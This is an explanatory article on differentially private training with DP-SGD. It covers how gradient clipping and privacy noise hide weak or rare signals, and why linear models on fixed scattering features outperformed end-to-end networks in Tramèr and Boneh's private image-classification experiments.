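# Why differentially private learning needs better features: how noise in DP-SGD limits learning of weak or rare signals

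## What does private training do to a gradient?

Differentially private training fits a machine-learning model to sensitive records, such as medical images or text messages, so that the finished model reveals little about any single record. The usual method limits how much one record can change the model during training and adds random noise to those changes. The resulting models are less accurate than ordinary ones. Does the noise hide weak and rare patterns first? If so, would a model lose less accuracy if it started from better features, meaning more useful quantities computed from the input?

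Tramèr and Boneh (2020) opened this discussion in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, with experiments on small image datasets. Differential privacy is older and widely used. The US standards agency NIST lists large technology companies and the Census Bureau among the organisations that have deployed it.

### The guarantee

The guarantee concerns pairs of datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra record. A training procedure A, which must involve chance, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if for every such pair, taken in either order, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

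P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Training produces a set of model weights, so adding one person's photo to the training data can raise the probability of getting any given kind of model to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ.

Chance makes this possible. In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, the privacy blogger Ted gives the example of a survey about illegal drugs. Each participant secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and answer Yes for heads and No for tails. A drug user then answers Yes with probability 75% and anyone else with probability 25%, a ratio of three, which corresponds to ε ≈ 1.1. A single Yes therefore doesn't prove that someone uses drugs. Yet if 400 of 1,000 people answer Yes, the analyst can subtract the expected 250 or so random Yeses and estimate that 150 of the 500 truthful answers,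 or 30%, were Yes. Private training relies on the same effect, since the noise that hides each person's data mostly cancels across many people.

To see what a given ε permits, imagine an attacker who knows every record except one and wants to find out whether that one was in the data. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, analyse this case. If the attacker initially assigns probability p to the record's presence and δ is zero, seeing the model can raise that probability to at most p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)). Putting in numbers:

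| ε | Largest probability ratio, e^ε | A 10% suspicion rises to at most | A 50% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 69% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, the attacker still has real doubt. At ε = 3, a 50-50 guess can become near-certainty in the worst case, and at ε = 8, the bound alone rules out almost nothing. Kazan and colleagues prove that with a small positive δ, nearly the same limits hold with high probability, say 99%, provided δ is far below the remaining 1%. Practitioners usually set δ well under 1/n for n records because, in the worst case, each record has a chance δ of being fully exposed, for an expected nδ exposed records.

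*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, calls ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for machine-learning models, a range that includes ε = 8, though it acknowledges that ε = 10 allows a probability ratio of 22,026. It defends this range partly with empirical evidence. Real attackers know much less than the attacker assumed in the guarantee, and in one experiment on language models even ε = 320 made the extraction of training data 15 times less successful. This evidence concerns particular attacks, and a better attack could weaken it. The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as a record. In most image experiments a record is one labelled image, so a person who contributed twenty images has weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

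### One step, with and without privacy

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the labels of the training examples. The gradient of the loss on one example has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving the weights a short way in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss on that example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a random batch of examples, averages their gradients, multiplies the average by a small learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights. A training run repeats this step thousands of times.

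In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues adapted stochastic gradient descent to train deep networks privately. They added noise at each training step, where they could enforce a bound on each record's influence. Adding noise only to the finished weights would be simpler, but there is generally no useful bound on how far one record can shift them, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, remains the most widely used technique, according to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025).

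1. Draw a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q = B/N, so that the batch holds B examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖g‖ is at most the threshold C, leave it alone; otherwise shrink it to length C and keep its direction. In symbols, replace g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by B.
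5. Multiply the result by η and subtract it from the weights.

The number σ is the noise multiplier. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, write σ_n for the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient, which is σC/B in this notation. Setting σ to zero and C to infinity gives ordinary SGD (*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, 2026).

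In a model with two weights, suppose a batch of three examples has gradients (0.6, 0.2), (0.3, −0.4) and (3, 4), and C = 1. The first two have lengths of about 0.63 and 0.5, so they pass unchanged. The third has length 5, so clipping divides it by 5, leaving (0.6, 0.8). The clipped gradients sum to (1.5, 0.6) and average (0.5, 0.2). Without clipping, the average would have been about (1.3, 1.27). Clipping has shortened the step and changed its direction, since the ordinary step changes both weights about equally, while the clipped one mostly changes the first.

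DP-SGD then adds noise with σ = 1. If the two random numbers are −0.6 and 0.9, the noisy sum is (0.9, 1.5) and the noisy average is (0.3, 0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by −0.03 and −0.05. The second weight now moves more than the first only because of the random noise.

In return, the third example is harder to detect. Removing it changes the clipped sum by a vector of length 1, compared with 5 for the raw sum, and removing any other example changes the clipped sum by at most 1. Noise proportional to C can therefore hide whether any one example was included, though σ = 1 hides it only weakly. By the classical formula for Gaussian noise, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, a single release of this sum with ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ needs σ of about 4.9. Averaged over three examples, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.6, which is too large for an average gradient of (0.5,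 0.2) to be useful. With 3,000 examples and the same average gradient, the standard deviation is 0.0016, which hardly matters. The noise is equally large in every coordinate, however small the gradient there, which is why weak signals are a concern.

*Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) explains that C is hard to choose because a large C requires more noise and a very small C distorts the gradients. In the example, C = 5 would have left all three gradients unclipped but added five times the noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. The exact value often matters less than one might expect, because the learning rate can compensate. If every gradient is longer than C, halving C and doubling η produces the same step, including the noise.

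### Why repeated steps use up the budget

A single step may reveal very little, but each later step can use the same records again. In *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, Steinke (2022) calls composition the most important property of differential privacy. Composition means that the combined results of several private analyses are still private, though with a greater total privacy loss. The simplest way to bound that total is to add the ε values of the steps. If two steps use independent noise, the probability of a pair of results is the product of the two probabilities, so the ratio between neighbouring datasets is at most e^ε · e^ε = e^(2ε). Under this rule, a thousand steps at ε = 0.01 would give a total of ε = 10.

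Adding up the privacy loss from each step overstates the total. Suppose an attacker sees T noisy gradient sums. The target record shifts each sum by C in the same direction, and each sum has independent noise of standard deviation σC. The attacker's best strategy is to average the sums, which leaves the shift at C but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σC/√T. Keeping the attacker as uncertain after T steps as after one therefore requires σ to grow in proportion to √T.

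Abadi and colleagues proved a result of this form for DP-SGD with random batches. For a suitable constant c, it is enough to choose

σ ≥ c · q · √(T log(1/δ)) / ε,

as long as ε is not too large compared with q²T. They also computed examples. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a run of 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass over the data, here 100 steps) costs ε = 1.26, and 400 epochs cost ε = 2.55. Four times the steps thus cost about twice the budget. An earlier composition theorem would have charged 9.34 and 24.22 for the same two runs, so much of what made private deep learning feasible was better bookkeeping. The square root is itself an approximation: Ponomareva and colleagues note that ε starts to grow in proportion to T once the number of steps is large relative to (σ/q)².

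When the privacy budget is fixed in advance, taking more steps requires more noise in each. Xu and Chen give the noise variance as proportional to the number of steps T, so the standard deviation grows like √T. Summing the noise over T steps multiplies it by another √T, so the accumulated noise grows like T. A constant gradient also accumulates like T, so repetition alone doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio, whereas in ordinary statistics it would. Longer private runs do often help up to a point, because a network needs many steps to learn, but practitioners have to choose the number of steps before they can set the noise.

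Larger batches also reduce the noise, up to a limit that follows from the same formula. Substituting q = B/N into σ_n = σC/B cancels the batch size and leaves noise on the average gradient proportional to C√(T log(1/δ))/(Nε). Ponomareva and colleagues plot the full relationship for ten million examples and 10,000 steps. The noise falls almost in inverse proportion to the batch size until the batch reaches roughly N√(ε/T), which is 100,000 examples at ε = 1, and then levels off. Beyond that point, lowering the noise requires a smaller C, fewer steps, a looser privacy budget or more data.

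Published values of ε warrant a little caution because the calculation assumes independent random sampling, while many implementations, including the one in the 2016 experiments, shuffle the data and split it into fixed-size batches. Researchers also tend to try many settings on the same private data without counting the search toward ε. Tramèr and Boneh don't count it either, but they compare methods after similar searches, and they checked that correct sampling didn't change their results.

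Abadi and colleagues reached test accuracies of 90%, 95% and 97% at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8 on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The same kind of network reached 98.3% without private training.

### Wheels, streets and features

Recognizing digits is an easy task. To see what noisy gradients do to a harder one, it helps to separate the parts of an input that matter from those that don't. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs of cars as an example. The wheel is the signal, because it marks the picture as a car. The street behind it is data noise, since it differs from one photo to the next and doesn't mark the picture as a car.

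Their mathematical version splits each input into two patches. One patch is y·v, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and v is a fixed vector that represents the wheel. The other is a random vector ξ that is unrelated to the label. The signal strength is the length of the signal vector, which is ‖u‖ in Xu and Chen's notation because they call the vector u. A large, sharp wheel has a longer vector than a small, blurred one. Real cars have several signals, and *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) observes that a network may recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows. A car that faces the camera may show no wheels. Xu and Chen therefore give each class a common signal and a rare one, which appears in only a minority of its examples.

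Private training adds noise to the gradient, drawn afresh at every step and independently of the photographs. This privacy noise differs from data noise, which is in the photographs themselves and would be there without any privacy.

Both kinds end up in the weights. A convolutional filter, the basic unit of an image network, multiplies a patch by its weights and adds up the products, so the gradient that a patch contributes is a multiple of the patch. Each car photo therefore pushes an active filter towards the wheel and towards the street in that photo. The pushes towards the wheel accumulate because they agree across photos, while those towards the streets point in different directions. Ding and colleagues write a filter's weights during training as a sum of four parts: the random starting values, some amount of v, some amount of each example's own ξ, and all the privacy noise added so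 far. A filter with a large amount of v has learned the signal, while one with large amounts of the individual ξ has memorised its training examples and will do badly on a new car in a new street.

A feature is a quantity that the model computes from the input and uses to predict, such as a number that is high when the photo contains a wheel. Features can be designed by hand or learned in training. A linear model on fixed features multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results, so private training only has to learn the weights. As Tramèr and Boneh explain, DP-SGD protects the gradients however each image was processed beforehand, so a fixed set of edge detectors that treats every image separately uses none of the privacy budget. Rescaling the features by their average over the whole training set does use some, because that average depends on everyone's records.

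A network trained privately from end to end must also learn its features. Its early layers start from random weights and must become wheel detectors by following gradients that already contain privacy noise, while the later layers learn to use whatever those detectors produce. In 2020, Tramèr and Boneh found that linear models on handcrafted features beat such networks at moderate privacy budgets. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues had avoided learning all the features privately on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships, cats and dogs. They took the convolutional layers from a network trained without privacy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset that they treated as public, and used DP-SGD only for the layers on top. At ε = 8 the model reached 73% accuracy, against about 80% when they retrained the same top layers without privacy.

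## Why does privacy noise hide weak and rare signals first?

Under a fixed privacy budget, noise accumulates as fast as a constant gradient, so if a pattern's signal starts out small relative to the noise, training for more steps doesn't change that. The signal's relative size depends on how many examples contain the pattern and how much of each example's clipped gradient points towards it.

### A model with one signal

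The following model illustrates this dependence and is not a published result. A training set has n examples, a fraction γ of which carry a signal, such as a wheel. Learning the signal means moving the weights along one fixed direction. For each example that carries the signal, the clipped gradient has a component sC in that direction, where s is between 0 and 1. The other examples' gradients have no component in that direction. Every step uses all n examples, and the gradients stay the same for all T steps. The learning rate scales signal and noise equally, so the calculation omits it.

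The average clipped gradient then has a component γsC along the signal's direction. Over T steps the signal adds up to

TγsC.

Privacy loss over many steps is easiest to add up with a different measure, the zero-concentrated privacy budget ρ, which Bun and Steinke (2016) describe in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. Roughly, the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probabilities under neighbouring datasets must behave no worse than a Gaussian variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. If one record can change a sum by at most C, releasing that sum with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC gives ρ = 1/(2σ²). These values add across steps, so T steps give ρ = T/(2σ²), and a total budget of ρ requires a noise multiplier of σ = √(T/(2ρ)).

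On the averaged gradient, the noise in any one direction has standard deviation σC/n. Independent draws partly cancel, so T of them add up to √T times that amount:

√T · σC/n = TC/(n√(2ρ)).

Dividing the accumulated signal by the accumulated noise gives

γsn√(2ρ).

The ratio no longer depends on T or C. The product γn is the number of examples that carry the signal, so with k such examples the ratio is ks√(2ρ). Fifty such examples among 50,000 give the same ratio as fifty among 50 million. Extra data helps with a rare signal only if some of the new examples carry it.

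To put in numbers, Bun and Steinke's conversion ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) translates the budget into the usual terms. At ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵ it gives ρ ≈ 0.17 and √(2ρ) ≈ 0.59. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, the ratio of signal to noise is then:

| Examples that carry the signal | s | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 0.01 | 102 | 295 | 724 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
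| 50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 15 | 36 |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 295, the noise is irrelevant. At 0.29, the noise is more than three times as large as the signal, and the weights end up displaced in the wrong direction with a probability of 38%, which is not much better than chance. Tightening the budget from ε = 8 to ε = 1 divides every ratio by about seven. The common signal stays far above the noise, but the signal found in 500 examples falls from well above the noise to level with it.

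Frequency and strength multiply, so one can make up for the other. Fifty examples with s = 0.5 produce the same ratio as 2,500 examples with s = 0.01. But greater strength can make up for rarity only up to a limit. Bun and Steinke prove that a budget of ρ for one record implies a budget of k²ρ for any group of k records, and that Gaussian noise attains this limit exactly. In the simple model, the ratio reaches the same limit when s = 1, so no other method with budget ρ could make the contribution of k examples easier to detect. For k = 1 the limit is 0.59, as expected, because privacy is meant to hide a pattern found in a single record.

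The privacy guarantee does not require s to be small, however. When s is 0.01, each example uses only a hundredth of its allowance on the signal. Features that raise s devote more of the allowance to the signal without weakening privacy, which is the main argument for better features.

### What makes s small

Clipping can produce a small s in two ways, depending on whether an example's gradient is longer or shorter than C.

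If a gradient is longer than the clipping threshold, clipping shrinks all of its parts in the same proportion. Suppose the threshold is 1, the part of the gradient along the signal has length 1, and the part from the photo's background has length 100. After clipping, the signal part has a length s of about 0.01. Backgrounds are often long because they have many coordinates. For example, random values with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 10,000 coordinates form a vector of length about 10.

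In *The importance of feature preprocessing for differentially private linear optimization*, Sun, Suresh and Menon (2023) construct an extreme case with two features. The first has the same large value μ in every example. The second is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so a linear classifier needs only this feature. An example that the model has not yet fitted has a gradient of length √(μ² + 1), with a component of only 1 along the useful feature. In ordinary training, the components along the first feature point in opposite directions for the two classes and cancel in the average. DP-SGD clips each gradient to length C before averaging, which reduces the useful component to C/√(μ² + 1), while the noise stays proportional to C.

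Sun and colleagues prove that when n < μ/ε, DP-SGD has substantial error on this dataset or on its mirror image with the labels swapped. They need both because a lucky starting point could solve one. No choice of threshold, batch size, learning rate or number of steps avoids this error. The simple model gives the same scaling. With s ≈ 1/μ and a signal in every example, the ratio is n√(2ρ)/μ, which falls below 1 once μ exceeds n√(2ρ). The signal is weak only relative to the offset that accompanies it, and subtracting that offset from the first feature would raise s to 1.

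In the other case, the gradient is shorter than C, so clipping leaves it unchanged, but the noise doesn't shrink with it. If C = 1 and an example's gradient has length 0.05, s can't exceed 0.05 even when the gradient points exactly along the signal. A patch contributes to a filter's gradient in proportion to its length, so a blurred wheel with half the signal strength contributes half as much, while the noise stays the same. *Normalized/Clipped SGD with Perturbation for Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization* (2022) notes that gradients shorter than C become more common as training goes on, because examples that the model already fits well have small gradients.

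Lowering the clipping threshold C would help the short gradients but cut the long ones further. Because the same C applies to every example, there may be no value that suits both a faint signal on a plain background and a strong signal on a busy one. Xu and Chen's bound on the test loss also contains the product of a group's share of the data, its signal strength and a clipping factor that shrinks as the length of the background grows.

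In practice, most per-example gradients seem to exceed the clipping threshold. Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023) observed this throughout training at standard noise settings in *Inference and Interference*. They also tested noise and clipping separately on CIFAR images. Ordinary training without clipping tolerated the amount of noise that ε = 1 requires, but clipping at the level of an ε = 1 model significantly reduced accuracy.

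That result fits the simple model. Without clipping, a gradient can be much longer than C, so the signal can be larger relative to the same noise. The gradient can also grow when noise pushes the weights off course, which helps correct the error. Private training requires clipping, however, and the damage comes from combining it with noise, because clipping limits how large the signal can get relative to the noise.

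### When examples disagree

Besides shortening the useful part of the gradient, clipping can move the point where training converges. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) show this in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* with a model that has one weight, x, and three training examples with the values −3, −3 and 9. The loss on each example is half the squared distance between x and the example's value, so the best x is the average of the values, 1. At x = 1, the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which sum to zero.

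With a clipping threshold of 1, the gradients become 1, 1 and −1. Their average is now 1/3, so training moves x away from the optimum, towards the pair at −3. It settles at −2.5, where the pair's two gradients of 0.5 balance the clipped −1. Before clipping, the single example at 9 could balance the other two only because its gradient was twice as long as theirs, and clipping removes that difference. An example with a rare signal may lose out in a similar way if it needs a large gradient to offset many ordinary examples that pull the weights elsewhere.

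In a second example from the same paper, the values are −3 and 3. The best x is 0, but for any x between −2 and 2 the clipped gradients are 1 and −1. These cancel, so if training starts at x = 1.5, x stays there.

Neither example involves any privacy noise, and copying the data a thousand times would not change either result. This error, the clipping bias, is separate from the ratio calculated above. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) determined how large it can be. If every example has the same gradient, clipping only slows training, because it shortens the steps without changing their direction. If the gradients differ, let τ be their typical distance from the average gradient. In the worst case, clipped training stops where the true gradient still has a length of about τ or τ²/C, whichever is smaller. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds, which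 also apply to DP-SGD. Its lower bound for small thresholds uses a minority of about 7% of the examples, whose optimum lies far from that of the rest. Raising the clipping threshold C reduces the bias but requires more privacy noise.

These are worst cases, and there is evidence that clipping often does less harm in real training. Chen and colleagues prove that the clipped average still points towards lower loss when the gradients scatter symmetrically around their mean, even if clipping shortens nearly all of them. They then projected gradients from private training on two real datasets onto random planes and found that the scatter was asymmetric at the start but quickly became close to symmetric. This probably explains why DP-SGD works as well as it does with small clipping thresholds. The projections are weaker evidence about rare signals, because fifty unusual gradients among 50,000 would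 hardly change the overall scatter, however much clipping shortened them.

### How far the simple model holds

The model uses full batches, whereas DP-SGD normally draws a random sample at each step. The difference matters little because the batch size cancels out of the noise on the average gradient. *Subsampling is not Magic* (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024) proves that, as the number of steps grows, this cancellation holds for the exact privacy calculation as well as for the approximate formula of Abadi and colleagues. Small batches also add sampling randomness, and large batches have a further advantage when there are fewer steps. The full-batch calculation is therefore not pessimistic.

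Considering only a single direction is a more serious simplification. A network has millions of weights, and DP-SGD adds equal noise to all of them. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so in a network with a million weights it is about a thousand times the noise along any one direction. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured the lengths of the gradient and the noise during the first epoch of training an image network at ε = 4. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, the clipped average gradient had a length of 0.33 and the noise a length of 5.71, a ratio of 0.06. With batches of 4,096, the ratio was 1.75. The larger batches offset part of that gain because they allow only a sixteenth as many steps per epoch for the noise to average out.

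Networks still learn something at a ratio of 0.06 because the gradient is concentrated in a few directions, while the noise spreads over all of them. In simulations based on the measured gradients, Shanmugam and colleagues compared the strongest direction in a layer's gradient before and after adding noise. Even at a batch size of 256, with noise that was in total 17 times as long as the gradient, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.90, where 1 means that they coincide. Weaker directions receive just as much noise but have less signal to offset it, as the simple model predicts.

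The same measurements on CIFAR-100 gave a ratio of only 0.20 with batches of 4,096, about a ninth of the CIFAR-10 figure. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images each, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, so a signal that belongs to one class is ten times rarer in CIFAR-100. That may explain some of the gap, but CIFAR-100 is also harder in other ways, and this comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of rarity.

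Gradients don't stay constant, as the analysis assumes. They shrink as the model fits the data, which makes late training noisier than this assumption implies. They can also grow when noise damages what the model has learned, and the larger gradients undo some of that damage, so part of the noise doesn't accumulate. This correction again favours strong and common signals, because it comes from the gradients of the examples that carry the signal.

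### Why a network's first steps are the hardest

The remaining assumption is that s stays the same throughout training. This is a tolerable approximation for a linear model on fixed features, but not for a network that has to learn its features, because the gradient towards a signal depends on how strongly the network already responds to it.

Ding and colleagues work this out for a small network whose filters raise their positive responses to a power q, with q greater than 2. At each step, the amount of the signal vector v in a filter grows by a quantity proportional to

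(slope of the activation at the current response) × ‖v‖².

With q = 3, the slope at a response z is 3z². A filter with random starting weights might respond to the wheel with a value of 0.001, which gives a slope of 0.000003. At a response of 0.1, the slope is 0.03, or 10,000 times as large. Learning therefore speeds up as the response grows, but it starts extremely slowly. In the simple model, s starts near zero and rises only if the filter learns, while the noise is at full size from the first step.

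Under this rule, a weak signal is learned slowly because its shorter vector lowers both the starting response and the factor ‖v‖². In Ding and colleagues' theorem, the time needed to learn the signal is proportional to 1/‖v‖^q, apart from a logarithmic factor, so for q = 3 halving the signal strength makes learning take about eight times as long. A rare signal also starts slowly because growth at each step is averaged over all examples, most of which contribute nothing to it. Training longer doesn't easily fix this, because privacy noise accumulates. Ding and colleagues' analysis limits the number of training steps for this reason, then derives a condition on the signal-to-noise ratio.

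The numbers depend on the activation function. The ordinary ReLU, which passes positive values through unchanged, has a slope of 1 as soon as a filter is active, so learning starts less slowly than with a power of 3. The theorem also assumes that no gradient is clipped. Slow starts also occur in other models and without privacy. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) studied ordinary SGD on problems of finding an unknown vector in a high-dimensional space. In all but the simplest problems, SGD uses almost all of the data to reach a noticeable correlation with that vector, then progresses rapidly. Private training adds noise to this already slow initial search.

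In real networks, noise seems to reduce accuracy slightly more when it comes early in training. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues argue in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) that the early gradient may be so small that noise sends training towards a worse region of the loss. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by allocating extra privacy budget to either the first or the last epoch, which reduced the noise in that epoch, while keeping the total ε the same. At ε = 3, accuracy was 49.6% with less noise in the first epoch and 48.0% with less noise in the last. At ε = 8, the figures were 54.0% and 52.0%. At ε = 1, the difference was only 0.4 points, about the size of the reported uncertainty.

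Watson and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, switching between ordinary SGD and DP-SGD partway through. The final loss depended on which method they used second. Networks that started with DP-SGD and switched to SGD recovered almost completely, while those trained in the reverse order lost much of their early advantage.

Watson and colleagues removed all noise and clipping after the switch, so their networks had many epochs to relearn features. Their result is evidence against the idea that a noisy start does permanent harm, and it shows that noise can also damage features that a network has already learned. A practitioner deciding how to allocate a fixed budget can use the experiment by Ganesh and colleagues, but not this one.

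Ganesh and colleagues add that the order reverses in convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the same lowest loss, so reducing noise at the end of training helps more than reducing it at the beginning. Fitting a linear model to fixed features with a standard loss is a convex problem. The gradient towards a useful feature has its full size from the first step, because the model doesn't have to learn a filter for the feature before using it.

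## What did handcrafted features show about private training?

A linear model on fixed features avoids the slow start, but it can't improve those features. In 2020, Tramèr and Boneh tested whether this trade-off is worthwhile in private training. The most accurate private network they knew of for CIFAR-10, from Papernot and colleagues' *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2020), classified 66.2% of the test images correctly at ε = 7.53, a fairly loose privacy budget. Linear models trained without privacy on handcrafted features could beat that figure, and some of those features were eight years old.

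Tramèr and Boneh found that handcrafted features outperform learned ones when training is private, and concluded that private learning had not yet had its "AlexNet moment". AlexNet was the network that beat handcrafted features in a large image-recognition contest in 2012, which led most of the field to learn features from data instead.

### Features from fixed wavelets

The features came from a scattering network, or ScatterNet, which Oyallon and Mallat (2014) describe in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*. It is laid out like a convolutional network, but its filters are wavelets fixed in advance, so it needs no training. A wavelet is a short ripple whose positive and negative parts cancel, so it gives no response to a patch of even sky. It responds strongly to an edge or stripe of matching width and angle. Tramèr and Boneh's version computes the features as follows.

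1. Filter the image with wavelets of two sizes, each at eight angles.
2. Each response is a complex number. Keep its magnitude and discard its phase, which mostly records the exact position of the edge.
3. Filter the magnitudes from the smaller wavelets again, this time with the larger ones, and keep the magnitudes of the results. These respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and textures.
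4. Average the original image and all the magnitudes over patches four pixels wide.

In symbols, S(x) = A|W₂|W₁x||, where W₁ and W₂ are the two rounds of wavelets and A is the averaging. S takes magnitudes before averaging because the raw responses oscillate around zero and would otherwise nearly cancel out. The averaging makes the features almost insensitive to shifts of a few pixels. Further rounds would add little because the plain average and the first two rounds capture over 98% of the signal energy on standard image benchmarks, according to a finding cited in *RIPPLE in Still Water* (2026).

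For each colour channel, this gives 81 maps: one plain average, 16 from the first round (two sizes times eight angles) and 64 from the second (eight first-round angles times eight second-round angles). A CIFAR-10 image has three channels of 32 × 32 pixels, and each map has 8 × 8 values after averaging, so the transform turns 3,072 numbers into 15,552, about five times as many.

Like any fixed transform of single images, this one uses no privacy budget. Among other handcrafted approaches, Tramèr and Boneh considered a dictionary of typical image patches, which supports linear models with over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the dictionary is learned from the training images, so each stage of the method would have needed its own private version.

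The scattering features still needed normalisation because they are magnitudes, which are never negative. All images therefore share a positive offset, like the one that makes DP-SGD fail in the example by Sun and colleagues. Tramèr and Boneh tried two kinds of normalisation. Group normalisation splits the maps of one image into groups and rescales each group to mean zero and variance one, which uses none of the privacy budget. Data normalisation rescales each map in the same way, using its mean and variance over the whole training set. To keep those statistics private, the procedure clips each image's contribution and adds noise to the averages. At the noise level that worked best on CIFAR-10, this uses roughly a tenth of the privacy budget allowed by ε = 3.

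After 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, a linear model trained with clipping but no noise reached 58.0% accuracy on the raw features, 67.8% with group normalisation and 70.7% with data normalisation. The best accuracy it ever reached was 71.1%, so normalisation mainly let the model get there sooner.

### Three models on three datasets

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST. On each, Tramèr and Boneh compared a linear classifier on scattering features, a small convolutional network on the same features, and an end-to-end network on the raw pixels. The end-to-end network was a strong baseline because it used the design of Papernot and colleagues, who had searched for an architecture that suits DP-SGD and replaced the usual ReLU with a bounded activation function to limit the size of the gradients.

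All models had a privacy budget of ε = 3 with δ = 10⁻⁵ and a clipping threshold of C = 0.1. For each planned number of epochs, Tramèr and Boneh computed the noise level that would use up the budget in the last epoch. They ran a similar search for every model over epochs, batch sizes, learning rates and types of normalisation, and did not count the search's privacy loss towards the budget.

| Dataset | Model | Trainable weights | Accuracy at ε ≈ 3 | Accuracy without privacy |
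|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear on scattering features | 40,000 | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| MNIST | Small network on scattering features | 33,000 | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | End-to-end network | 26,000 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear on scattering features | 40,000 | 89.7% | 91.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small network on scattering features | 33,000 | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | End-to-end network | 26,000 | 86.0% | 90.1% |
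| CIFAR-10 | Linear on scattering features | 155,000 | 67.0% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small network on scattering features | 187,000 | 69.3% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | End-to-end network | 551,000 | 59.2% | 80.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the end-to-end network beats the linear model by nearly nine points without privacy but trails it by nearly eight at ε = 3. That privacy guarantee lowers the end-to-end network's accuracy by 21 points, compared with about four for either model on scattering features. The end-to-end network must lead again at a large enough privacy budget, but ε = 7.53 was not enough. Papernot and colleagues reported 66.2% there, which the linear model passed at about ε = 2.6 before reaching 67.0% at ε = 3.

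The small network on scattering features loses hardly more accuracy to privacy than the linear model does, even though it has to learn its own layers from random weights with noisy gradients. Private training can evidently learn some layers when the input is already good. On CIFAR-10, depth could account for part of this network's advantage over the end-to-end one, because it has three layers instead of eight. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the two networks are equally deep, and the one on scattering features is still more accurate, by 0.6 and 3.0 points.

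The linear models were also much less sensitive to their settings. Across the search on CIFAR-10, their accuracy ranged from 59.5% to 67.0%, with a median of 65.4%. The end-to-end network ranged from 39.4% to 59.2%, with a median of 52.5%, so its best configuration was slightly less accurate than the worst linear one. This helps privacy somewhat in practice, because someone who can pick settings almost at random has less need to search for them by repeatedly using the private data.

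Learned features have since outperformed scattering features in private training, for example in *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022). *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) still calls the scattering results compelling, particularly at small ε.

### Are the better models just smaller?

The table shows that on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the linear model is more accurate than the end-to-end network, even though it has 1.5 times as many weights. So although DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, having too many weights doesn't explain the end-to-end network's lower accuracy on these two datasets.

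On CIFAR-10 the end-to-end network is the largest of the three, so Tramèr and Boneh trained a reduced version with half as many filters per layer and one convolutional layer fewer. It had 168,000 weights, close to the linear model's 155,000, and reached 60.7%. Removing more than two thirds of the weights had gained 1.5 points and left a gap of 6.3. (The reduced network also edged past the worst linear configuration, so the claim that any linear setting beats the best end-to-end result is true only of the larger network.)

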